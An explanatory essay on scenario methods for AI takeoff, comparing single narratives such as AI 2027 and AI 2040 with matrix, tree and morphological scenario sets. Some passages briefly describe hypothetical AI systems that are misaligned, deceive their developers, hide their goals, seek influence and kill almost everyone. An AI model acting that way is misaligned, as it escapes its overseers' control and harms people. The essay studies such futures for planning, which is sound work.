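# Single-narrative and branching scenarios for anticipating AI takeoff

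## What are single-narrative and branching scenarios?

A scenario describes a possible future. Armed forces, companies and governments have used scenarios since the early Cold War to prepare for events they could not forecast with much confidence. In recent years, researchers have written scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about the possibility that AI systems will reach human ability and then quickly go far past it.

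An organization preparing for AI takeoff, such as a finance ministry or an AI company, can have its staff study either one detailed story with dates or several contrasting futures. The best-known example of a single story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional American company's AI systems speed up AI research until, over the course of 2027, they outdo all humans at all tasks. Staff who study several futures look for plans that would work in most of them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, in which AI progress by the end of the decade has slowed, continued or taken off.

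Several scenarios can cover more possible futures than a single narrative, but usually in less detail, because few organizations have time to achieve both breadth and depth. Around 1970, planners at the French arm of the oil company Shell tried out four scenarios. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that giving each one the detail of a normal plan would have almost quadrupled their work.

### The main terms

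A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, that is definite enough to check later. "AI agents will write most new code at the ten largest banks by the end of 2028" is a forecast. A scenario describes a path the future might take or a state it might end in, with or without a probability attached. A story in which a freely downloadable model lets small criminal groups shut down hospitals is a scenario even if its writer thinks it unlikely. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) makes the same distinction in its list of what planners require of a scenario, which must be possible but need not be likely.

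A single-narrative forecast is one detailed, dated story that its authors offer as their best guess or as a representative path. *AI 2027* is the standard example. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI, while their medians, the years by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. The title therefore did not mean that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2027.

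A scenario set is a group of contrasting futures meant to be used together, usually without probabilities. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) sets out four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judges all four plausible. The most common way to produce a set is the 2x2 matrix, which combines the extremes of two uncertain factors to get four futures. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) combines how fast AI advances with how ready the workforce is, so one of its four futures has to pair rapid progress with unprepared workers.

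In a scenario tree, several paths share a beginning and divide at named events. Planners sometimes put a probability on each branch. For example, they might give a 50 percent chance that some company automates most of its AI research by a certain date and, if that happens, a 30 percent chance that governments then force a slowdown. The path through both events has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. Automation without a slowdown gets 35 percent, and the remaining 50 percent goes to the branch where automation does not happen by that date. If paths can rejoin as well as divide, the tree becomes a network. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) recommends networks for studying routes to human-level AI, partly because one such method typically holds 30 to 50 scenarios, while traditional methods hold two to eight.

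Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one months or years, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to his book on the subject. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. *AI 2027* has AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone within about a year, and describes a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible. Bostrom's scale is coarse enough that this whole range, from about ten weeks to five years, counts as moderate. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy published a definition in which takeoff starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it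 could automate all of them. Under that definition, a takeoff can be well under way before any system matches humans in every area.

Finally, a discontinuity is a change too abrupt, or too different in kind, to predict from earlier trends. A fast takeoff can still be continuous. If AI capability doubled every three months on a steady curve, analysts could predict the takeoff by extending the curve. It would be a discontinuity if a new training method produced in one step the capability that the curve had projected for ten years later.

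Planners turned from forecasts to scenarios mainly because of discontinuities. Wack complained that forecasts are usually right, so people come to rely on them, and then they fail at turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was for 2.1 percent economic growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

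The scenario method began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. Kahn was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. The reasoning behind the stories came later. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a history based on archives, describes a 1957 survey in which Kahn and a colleague, Irwin Mann, separated "statistical uncertainty", which analysts can calculate, from "real uncertainty", which comes from people's differing assumptions and objectives. No computer of the time could reduce real uncertainty to odds, and Kahn used scenarios to address it.

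Kahn wanted a scenario to show how exactly a situation might come about, step by step, and what alternatives each actor has at each step for preventing it, diverting it or helping it along. Working out only the sequence of steps leads to the later single-narrative format, while exploring the alternatives leads to the branching one.

In 1961 Kahn left to found the Hudson Institute, which from 1964 sold companies access to its work on the future for between $5,000 and $25,000. Others developed the branching side. By 1971 a group at the Stanford Research Institute had drawn what it called a "tree of alternative future histories". The group listed possible conditions for the economy, domestic politics, technology and so on, and threw out combinations that contradicted themselves. More than forty histories survived, reaching thirty years ahead, and the group condensed them into five main branches.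 (Fosbrook, who has studied the procedure closely, finds it convoluted and unconvincing.)

Shell took up scenarios through Pierre Wack, a planner who knew Kahn's work. His colleagues tried out four scenarios for France in a 2x2 matrix: natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and France would liberalize its oil market or leave it alone. Wack thought that combining obvious uncertainties gave managers simplistic, conflicting strategies and little help in choosing among them. He came to value identifying what past events had already determined about the future, as when rain on the upper Ganges means there will be a flood downstream a few days later. Shell's planners went on to write scenarios of an oil supply disruption before the 1973 crisis, and that episode made the method famous.

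The 2x2 matrix was nevertheless the technique that spread. In 1987 Shell's head of planning, Arie de Geus, began holding conferences for executives and academics, and Global Business Network, a Californian consulting company, grew out of that group. Its consultants ran matrix workshops for corporate clients, and many futurists still call the 2x2 the "GBN matrix". Amorim Varum and Melo, in *Directions in Scenario Planning Literature*, credit two writers with popularizing Shell's technique: Peter Schwartz, who had worked on scenarios at Shell and helped to found the network, and Kees van der Heijden. The matrix is quick to teach and fits on one slide, which probably helped it spread. By the 2000s so many rival techniques existed that *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeated another scholar's phrase for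 the field, "methodological chaos". Amorim Varum and Melo report a more worrying complaint, that nobody had adequately tested most of these techniques.

The AI line began separately and much more casually. In June 2021 AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop to gather a collection of scenarios. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) told participants to write plausible histories of the future, pick out the implausible parts of one another's drafts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), revise and repeat. Some people wrote ordinary fiction about a day in somebody's life. According to Sun's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), others, including Kokotajlo, wrote timelines that started from the present. Kokotajlo's timeline appears to have grown into an essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which was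 the forerunner of *AI 2027*, the most famous single narrative about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists among its aims to "fill out the space" of plausible scenarios so as to reduce bias.

### Where the formats run together

The number of futures a scenario describes is a poor guide to whether it is single-narrative or branching. *AI 2027* has a shared beginning and two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", so it is a tree with one fork. The team finished one ending and then wrote the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Kokotajlo told Sun that the future is a branching tree, that events are extremely unlikely to follow the published story exactly, and that more branches would help protect readers from an illusion of certainty.

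Scenario sets have moved the other way. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, starts like a matrix with two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control it. But its five scenarios are dated stories with companies, leaks and summit meetings, and each has two endings. The "Take-off" scenario reads much like *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the people who gave the think tank comments.

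*AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios still differ in how much their futures disagree. Both endings of *AI 2027* start from roughly the same premises, so a ministry official who suspects that AI progress will stall finds no branch in which it does. The Centre's "Plateau" scenario covers that possibility but doesn't indicate how much weight to give it, while *AI 2027* at least offers a best guess about what will happen.

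A single narrative can also be a recommendation rather than a forecast. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040*, which Rodriguez and Cox introduce as what the group thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement in AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Checking this scenario against events in 2030 would show whether governments took the advice, but very little about the group's forecasting skill.

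### Four kinds of evidence that a method works

People who say that a scenario method "worked" may mean any of four things. The first is accuracy, meaning that the statements in the scenario came true. The second is judgment, meaning that people who used it got better at estimating probabilities or noticed possibilities they would have missed. The third is action, meaning that an organization decided, bought or rehearsed something before the event that it otherwise would not have. The fourth is outcome, meaning that the organization came through the shock better than it would have without the exercise. Evidence for an earlier item in this list is mostly not evidence for the later ones.

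A scenario can damage readers' judgment even when it is accurate. *AI 2027* treats its account through 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because the early part extends existing trends and the later part depends on AI speeding up its own development. Readers who see the early part come true may become too confident in the later part. A scenario can also improve judgment without being accurate. In one of the war games played in preparation for *AI 2027*, someone proposed using advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector. The players worked out that it could make treaties easier to verify but could also set off purges and a coup. They learned something about how a technology might upset politics, whether or not anyone ever builds the device.

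Better judgment does not reliably turn into action, and the best evidence comes from Wack, Shell's own planner. In 1971 the company's top managers received four scenarios that were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures. The managers routinely decided whether to risk $50 million on an oil prospect, so they were not afraid of uncertainty, but they could do nothing with the scenarios. The next year's scenarios were received much better, with long meetings and an appreciative audience. Yet months later Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on them.

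Companies that act on a forecast may take the wrong action. In the 1960s energy companies trusted forecasts of growth in chemicals and nuclear power, invested heavily and, Fosbrook notes, ended up with chronic overcapacity. Preparing too early can also be expensive, even when the warning is correct. For this reason, Shell's planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios in 1973 to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a disruption that arrived five or fifteen years late. An AI company that halted hiring this year because it expected a takeoff next year would also risk acting too early.

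A good outcome is weak evidence that the method works. The organization may have been lucky, rich, or run by people who would have coped anyway, and firms that invest in scenarios are probably better managed than average. Fosbrook considers a direct link between Shell's scenarios and its financial success questionable. Better evidence would come from comparing organizations that used scenarios with similar ones that faced the same shock without them, but such comparisons are rare.

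Fame is not evidence of any of the four. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but not whether reading it improved his estimates or changed any decision.

No organization has yet been through an entire AI takeoff, so evidence about outcomes has to come from oil, finance, war, natural disasters and pandemics, and it transfers imperfectly. Shell had about a year between its 1972 scenarios and the embargo, and an oil company that misread the first months could still cancel tankers and refineries in the years that followed. A slow takeoff would give governments and companies similar time to correct mistakes. In a takeoff lasting weeks, they would have to rely almost entirely on what they had already decided and rehearsed, so evidence about actions taken beforehand deserves more weight for AI than for oil.

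## How is a single-narrative AI forecast written, and what is it for?

A single-narrative forecast usually starts in the present and moves forward one period at a time. The writer decides what will most likely happen in the first year, takes that as given, and asks what would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* this way in 2021, and his group, the AI Futures Project, later used a far more laborious version for *AI 2027*. In 2026 the group also used the technique to test whether a policy would work.

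### One year at a time

Kokotajlo's instructions are to write a history of 2022, assume it all happened, write 2023 on that basis, and repeat. The writer then has to account for the consequences of earlier years in each new one. In the 2024 chapter, a shortage of AI chips eases because manufacturers have had time to build new factories. In the 2026 chapter, AI assistants become good enough for serious paid work, investment rises sharply, and chips run short again.

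Kokotajlo wrote his story in chronological order because "Most stories are written backwards." An author usually knows the ending and arranges events to reach it. Kokotajlo meant to keep going until the story arrived at extinction, utopia or wherever else it led, though he published only the years to 2026. He set himself the modest standard of not knowing of another story that was just as detailed and clearly more plausible. At many points he kept something he found implausible because he could think of nothing better and had to move on.

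A single-narrative forecast will almost certainly be wrong as a whole. If each of five years has a 50 percent chance of going roughly as written, given that the earlier years did, the chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The same calculation applies to any equally detailed story, so it makes sense to compare the forecast with rival stories.

A subtler problem with always choosing the most likely next event is that the story will contain too few strange events. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland gives the example of a very strange event that has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will always leave it out. If ten different events of that kind were possible, three or four would happen each year on average, but the story would have none. Lifland suspects that this made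 *AI 2027* too normal. But each strange event the team added would have been very unlikely on its own and easy for critics to attack.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo estimates in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the 2021 story took him about two months of half-time work. *AI 2027* took around five people more than half a year, working full time. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped that version and did it again.

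For 2025 and 2026 the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Extrapolation stops working once AI systems do much of the research, so for the later stages the team estimated how long each milestone would take to reach from the one before if only humans improved the software, and then how much AI would speed up the work. For example, a step that would take human researchers ten years would take about ten weeks at 50 times the speed. In the published story, AI systems match the best human coders in March 2027 and are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December.

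Trends are little help in predicting how presidents or rival companies would react. When the writers reached the stranger parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games and took ideas from what the players did. They ran about 25 of these tabletop exercises. They considered publishing the events of one game as the scenario but decided to write their own.

More than 100 people then commented on the draft, including think-tank researchers and congressional staff in Washington. The experts could only guess about politics. In an early draft, a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. The actual bill did not, and the published version has basically no meaningful regulation. JD Vance wins the 2028 election in the story, but Kokotajlo told Sun that readers shouldn't make much of that. Finally, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

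The website also carries long research supplements, but the models in them mostly did not produce the dates in the story. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished much of the computing-power forecast early and used it in the scenario. The forecasts of when superhuman coders would arrive, and how fast things would go after that, came later, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Those later forecasts influenced the spacing between milestones, but otherwise they mainly explain the reasoning behind dates the team had already chosen, so they are not independent support for the story.

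The team wrote what they considered most probable on the biggest questions, such as the timeline, whether the AI systems would be misaligned (have goals their makers did not intend) and how far the government would get involved. They filled in the rest with details they did not always think likely. For instance, they had to give their fictional AI some particular goals, and chose the pursuit of things useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence. Lifland recalls giving that hypothesis perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

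For the second ending, the team wanted a version in which humanity slows down and survives even if making AI safe takes a long time. They tried for a while but could not write one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. This showed them a gap in their explanation of a good outcome that writing the first ending had not revealed. In the ending they published, the leading company has only a few months to switch to a safer design, and the design happens to work. Lifland considers this uncomfortably dependent on luck. The failed drafts don't prove that a safer path is impossible, since a group with more diplomats might have found one.

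### Why the title says 2027

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the first draft began in January 2024. The group defines AGI as AI better than top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the story's timeline because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds, "because it would be annoying to change".

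The most likely year for AGI to arrive can fall well before the median year. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the other 45 percent spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. AGI forecasts tend to be lopsided in this way because the earliest possible arrival date is the present, while the latest could be many decades away.

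The same lopsidedness affects any story built in stages. At the time of the AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates were about 2032 for the full automation of coding and 2035 for AGI, three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The medians of long-tailed quantities do not add up to the median of their total, so a writer who gives every stage its median length will tend to reach the end of the story before the median date.

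Many readers took the year in the title as a deadline for the prediction. When the group published a new model with later dates in December 2025, newspapers reported a retreat. An *Inc.* headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", although in the scenario's darker ending the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects other errors in the coverage. *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, among others, had compared the old most likely year with newer figures based on medians, and had credited Kokotajlo with dates that the model's website displayed using Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

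The group concedes that it did not report its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Choosing 2027 was defensible, but putting it in the title was probably a mistake, because many people who hear about a scenario never learn more than its name.

An organization that has to be ready in time needs to know how likely different arrival dates are, which the story alone does not show. If being late would be disastrous, a one-in-five chance of an early arrival may matter more than the median. Lifland put a 20 percent chance on full automation of coding by about the end of 2027, and a 75 percent chance on it by the late 2030s or 2040.

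### What the detail is for

The team's main argument for the format is that writing a full story exposes gaps in the writer's thinking. "Painting the whole picture makes us notice important questions", they write in *AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario in 2021, he began to wonder how chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that customers would then demand more personality. While writing a later, unpublished scenario, he noticed that once one company pulled ahead, its rivals would have a reason to call for safety regulation. A regulator who expected this could have a draft rule ready when those rivals wanted one.

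Dates make a story checkable. They also make disagreements easier to locate, even between amateurs. Kokotajlo describes two people whose scenarios match for three years, after which one has an explosion in AI capability and the other a gradual change in the economy. They now know what they disagree about and roughly when events will settle it. (His own 2021 story got many things wrong, but enough right to lend credibility to the next one.)

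The writer of a story also has to keep deciding what happens next. Late in *AI 2027*, the writers had to choose moves for systems smarter than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They thought that writing only that the AI finds some way to win would lose much of the project's value, so they worked out who would trust the systems with what, and when.

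All of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Nobody has compared them with a similar team that spent the same months on an ordinary report. The evidence is also mostly about what the writers learned. A minister who reads the finished text doesn't see the failed drafts, so an organization that wants this benefit should probably have its own staff write a scenario.

### Testing a policy with a story

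The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy recommendation by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. At each step, the writer asks "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether everyone has already done what best serves their own interests, given what the others are doing. If the story depends on China keeping a treaty it could gain by breaking, the writer has to explain why China keeps it.

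One of the group's examples adds a strict liability law for AI companies to the world of *AI 2027*. The leading American company is using an AI that makes its research 50 times faster but may be misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company must choose between continuing, which risks losing control of the system, and giving up its lead. The law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does little to affect this choice. A supporter of liability can reply that the greater danger is criminals misusing AI in a world where courts still work. The group accepts that reply and says that arguing over which future is more likely is part of the exercise's purpose.

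The other example comes from the group's next scenario, a plan in which the United States and China agree to pause development before either has a superhuman coder. While writing it, the group realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for each country to check what the other's data centers were doing, and much of that technology did not exist. They added an earlier crash program to develop it and changed what they were asking governments to do now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander estimates that the technology would take one to two years to get ready. A government that waited for the crisis before funding it would have no way to verify the deal, and a fast takeoff would not leave time to try again.

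Failing the test counts against a policy much more than passing counts in its favor, because a writer can always change the imagined world until a favorite policy works. The group therefore suggests asking how much the writer had to change. It treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid.

### AI 2040, a recommendation in story form

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the group tries to put its own policy through this test at full length. In the launch announcement, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain that superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030 without the deal between the United States and China. The group chose the later date deliberately. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group is uncertain about timelines and wants its scenarios to use different years.

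In the story, candidates in the 2028 presidential election argue over what to do about AI, and the winner carries out one of five plans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarizes them:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down together |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | Uses up its lead on safety, roughly as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
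| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts frontier AI development down |

Only Plan A is described fully, year by year, although this looks like a scenario tree. That makes the comparison uneven, because difficulties that are visible in a detailed plan can go unnoticed in an outline.

A story written to test a plan can assume what some actors will do, whereas a prediction tries to guess what every actor will do. In Plan A, Alexander explains, the writers assume that America acts wisely, but other countries must still behave believably and try to thwart it when that suits them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* therefore treats adopting the plan as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. If governments never adopt the plan, critics can test only the reasoning.

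The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Assuming the worst about the other 1.5 percent, it calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its aims within about that time.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses the plan's own figures to criticize it. The deal pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the group's estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an uncontrolled takeoff about five times faster. Takeoff would then be about 25 (5²) times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 (5⁴) times faster if it collapsed in 2040. In *Plan A*, a list of further research the group wants, Larsen (2026) estimates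 that a tenfold cut in computing power slows takeoff about sixfold, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If a tenfold increase speeds it up by the same factor, takeoff in 2040 could be about 150 to 4,000 times faster. Larsen suggests writing a version of the plan that limits computing power instead. Davidson would have struggled to make such a precise objection to a plan that merely called for international cooperation.

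The group noticed another problem only after publication. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regrets that the scenario has almost no important American regulation before the deal with China. He now thinks strong domestic rules would probably come first and make the deal easier. Six authors had worked on the scenario, mostly for about a year, so people can examine a single story carefully and still not question its basic order of events.

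### The costs, and the case for many scenarios

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that telling one story has drawbacks. Readers cannot tell which parts the writers are confident about, because a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward in a story. They also cannot tell which details matter to the argument, so people end up debating minor points. A policymaker with only ten minutes would learn more from a list of principles.

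Including recommendations in a scenario can also confuse readers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Richard Ngo, who helped to critique Plan A while the group was writing it, complained that readers struggle to separate what the group wants from what it merely considers realistic. Ngo also proposed removing the dates, since people would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then dismiss the story for having no dates. The group has published a supplement that separates its hopes from its forecasts, but judging by what happened with *AI 2027*, most readers probably won't open it.

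Making a story concrete can mislead its writers too, leaving them more confident while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. They may also overestimate the story's probability, because people tend to judge events they can easily imagine as more likely. The group considers anchoring, or becoming too attached to one version of the future, perhaps the biggest risk. Outside reviewers can point out confusing passages but are less help with anchoring, since they are reacting to the same story.

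The group proposes writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, and favoring policies that work in most of them. Larsen would like a large collection of competing stories, including both predictions and recommendations. Possible subjects include an indefinite halt, a plan that begins with domestic regulation, arms control for AI chips, and a single international project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN.

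So far few people have taken up the invitation. A contest for alternatives to *AI 2027* drew about 15 entries, most of them poor by Kokotajlo's account. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves on to global governance. Lifland was also disappointed, especially given how much attention the original received. Time is an obvious obstacle. In July 2026 the group itself was unsure whether to begin another scenario, because "these megaprojects take so much time".

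Scenarios can also be written with much less work. In workshops, Kokotajlo has given people three hours to write one each. The organizers then printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order from the fastest takeoff to the slowest, and everyone walked along reading them. A ministry could do this in a day. Its staff would see how much they disagreed, but the scenarios would probably leave out futures that contradicted an assumption they all shared, because each person had written only the future they expected.

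## How do matrix and branching methods produce a set of AI futures?

Matrix and branching methods are meant to include futures that none of the participants expect. Planners first choose combinations of conditions, then write the stories. A planner who draws a four-cell grid has to write a story for every cell, including any that seem implausible.

### A 2x2 matrix for AI

Policy Horizons Canada's *Scenarios in the Horizons Foresight Method* (2018), a government guide, describes the matrix as the simplest scenario method. In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde write that the consultants who spread it in the 1980s served managers with less time and smaller strategy budgets than before.

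One worked example of the usual eight-stage method follows an invented mining company that supplies metals for electric-car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years. Its planners list everything that could affect the company's value, diagram what causes what, and group the causes into clusters, such as electric-car sales and interest rates. They give each important cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes. Sales might be 20 million or 100 million cars, and the Bank of England's base rate might be -2 percent or 15 percent. Then they rank the clusters by uncertainty, combine the outcomes of the top two, and write a story for each of the four combinations.

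For AI, the starting question might be what a finance ministry can expect to collect in taxes in 2032. The axes could be the two variables with which the Centre for Future Generations introduces its scenarios, speed of progress and concentration of control. Progress is fast if automated research drives AI toward general-purpose agents that need no supervision, and gradual if it levels off into narrower products. The ministry might name the four futures like this:

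| | One dominant developer | Many competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Runaway Leader | Scramble |
| Gradual progress | Utility Company | Crowded Market |

In Runaway Leader, one company's AI systems do most of the valuable work in the economy, so the ministry has to tax that company or forgo the revenue, and taxing it is difficult if it is foreign. In Scramble, several developers reach the same point within months of one another, and none dares to slow down. In Utility Company, AI improves slowly and one firm supplies nearly everybody, so the worries are the firm's prices and dependence on it. In Crowded Market, many sellers offer cheap, specialized tools, and tax revenue changes about as slowly as it did with earlier software.

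People using the grid have to write scenarios they would otherwise skip. Staff who assume that fast progress must end in a monopoly still have to write Scramble and explain how the rivals keep up. Employees might change jobs and take the methods with them, or somebody might publish a powerful model.

### What two axes leave out

This matrix doesn't show whether people can control the AI. The company in Runaway Leader might have an obedient system or one that is deceiving it, and the ministry would need very different plans for the two. Adding control as a third yes-or-no factor gives eight futures, and adding cooperation between the United States and China as a fourth gives sixteen.

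*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard recipe has no room for a third factor. Under the textbook method, planners who find one of the four combinations implausible should conclude that their axes are not independent, merge them into one, and take a replacement from further down the list. A third factor can therefore only replace one of the first two. In an exercise about AI, this rule could exclude an important question. A team convinced that fast progress always produces a single winner would judge Scramble implausible and merge speed with control. The exercise would then leave out whether rivals can keep up, on which much AI policy depends.

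Roth and colleagues also object that the two ends of an axis often leave out other possibilities. In one published matrix on digital technology, an axis runs from laissez-faire government to a government that actively builds new industries, which leaves no place for central planning. Treating the four ends of the matrix's two axes as separate yes-or-no questions gives 16 combinations (2⁴), of which the matrix shows four. Many of the other twelve would be dull or peculiar, but probably not all. The AI matrix has the same weakness. Its control axis runs from one dominant developer to many, so no corner fits two rivals a few months apart, which is roughly the situation in *AI 2027*.

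Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, show that planners interpret the matrix in quite different ways, even within the same school. The paper's subtitle, "Grid or frames?", suggests the difference. Planners who treat the matrix as a grid can ask where the world is on it and which way it is moving. If each corner is a separate frame for looking at the problem, a point halfway between two corners means very little. A workshop that doesn't settle which interpretation it is using could get stuck arguing over whether a two-year takeoff counts as fast. In a passage that Derbyshire and colleagues quote, Ramirez and Wilkinson also warn that planners "rush to reduce anxiety associated with uncertainty", using probability or plausibility as a reason to stop inquiring.

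Derbyshire and colleagues take this danger seriously but think the right choice of axes counteracts it. Managers tend to project the present forward and adjust it only where they have good evidence of change. Nokia had plenty of evidence about the features phone buyers wanted but little about touchscreens, and it lost its market to companies that sold touchscreen phones. Putting the two least understood factors on the axes forces managers to think about what they would prefer to leave out.

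"Least understood" here refers to the factors with the most evidence missing, which is different from having even odds. Somebody who knows two tennis players well may give each a 50 percent chance of winning, and so may somebody who has never heard of either, but with far less evidence. For AI, planners can find out a fair amount about how many chips factories will produce over the next two years. They have much less evidence about how far automated research would speed itself up, so that factor is the better choice for an axis.

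Oliver (2023) offers a more practical defense in *Scenario planning*, based on 16 years of running matrix workshops for media companies and others. Oliver argues that a usable result matters more than a sophisticated method. Participants, Oliver reports, often arrive saying that things change too fast for planning to be worthwhile. Working through the extremes of the matrix then makes them find strategies for conflicting conditions, and they leave more confident. This is a consultant's account of their own workshops, though, and confident managers may still be unprepared. In Oliver's earlier survey of British broadcasting executives, many used scenario planning but were less satisfied with it than with tools such as customer segmentation.

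A matrix is probably a good way to get a skeptical board to spend an afternoon on AI takeoff. It isn't enough on its own, because it has only two axes, and speed, control of the systems and relations between governments all matter.

### Crossing every factor

In morphological analysis, planners choose as many factors as they think matter, give each a few possible values, list every combination, and remove those whose values are inconsistent with each other.

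The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, describes a study by Hua and Belfield of whether European competition law would still work as AI develops. The study had four factors with three values each and one with six, which makes 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations. That was too many to assess, so Hua and Belfield tested the law against each factor separately. This approach hides interactions between factors. For example, human-level AI in 20 years may look safer than in five when timing is considered alone, but if AI turns out to be easy to control, getting it sooner might be better. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers.

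Smaller teams can manage by checking pairs of values instead of whole futures. Five yes-or-no factors produce 32 combinations but only ten pairs of factors. If the planners decide that a "yes" on one factor cannot go with a "no" on another, they remove every future containing that pair, which is eight of the 32. When the factors are yes-or-no, ruling out one pair of values always removes a quarter of the original list, however many factors there are. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that each mistake affects many futures.

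### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI futures in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They settled on five factors: how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would get along. For each factor, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, giving 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Testing every outcome against every other eliminated 19 of these as implausible or incoherent. From the remaining 13, the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the other eight were not written up as stories.

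The June 2026 update has six factors. The reviewers of the first set had pointed out problems with the categories, and the Office separated job losses from adoption, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also scores each factor from 1 to 5. Six scales of that kind allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and the update develops five of them:

| AI progress by 2030 | Scenario | Main features |
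|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, little disruption |
| Slows | Open Frontier | Freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Takes off | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides its goals |

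Planners need the additional factors to distinguish Slow Burn from Open Frontier, because both have the lowest score for capability and so look the same on speed of progress alone. Slow Burn scores 4 out of 5 for security and Open Frontier only 2, mainly because anyone in Open Frontier can download a model good enough to attack with.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

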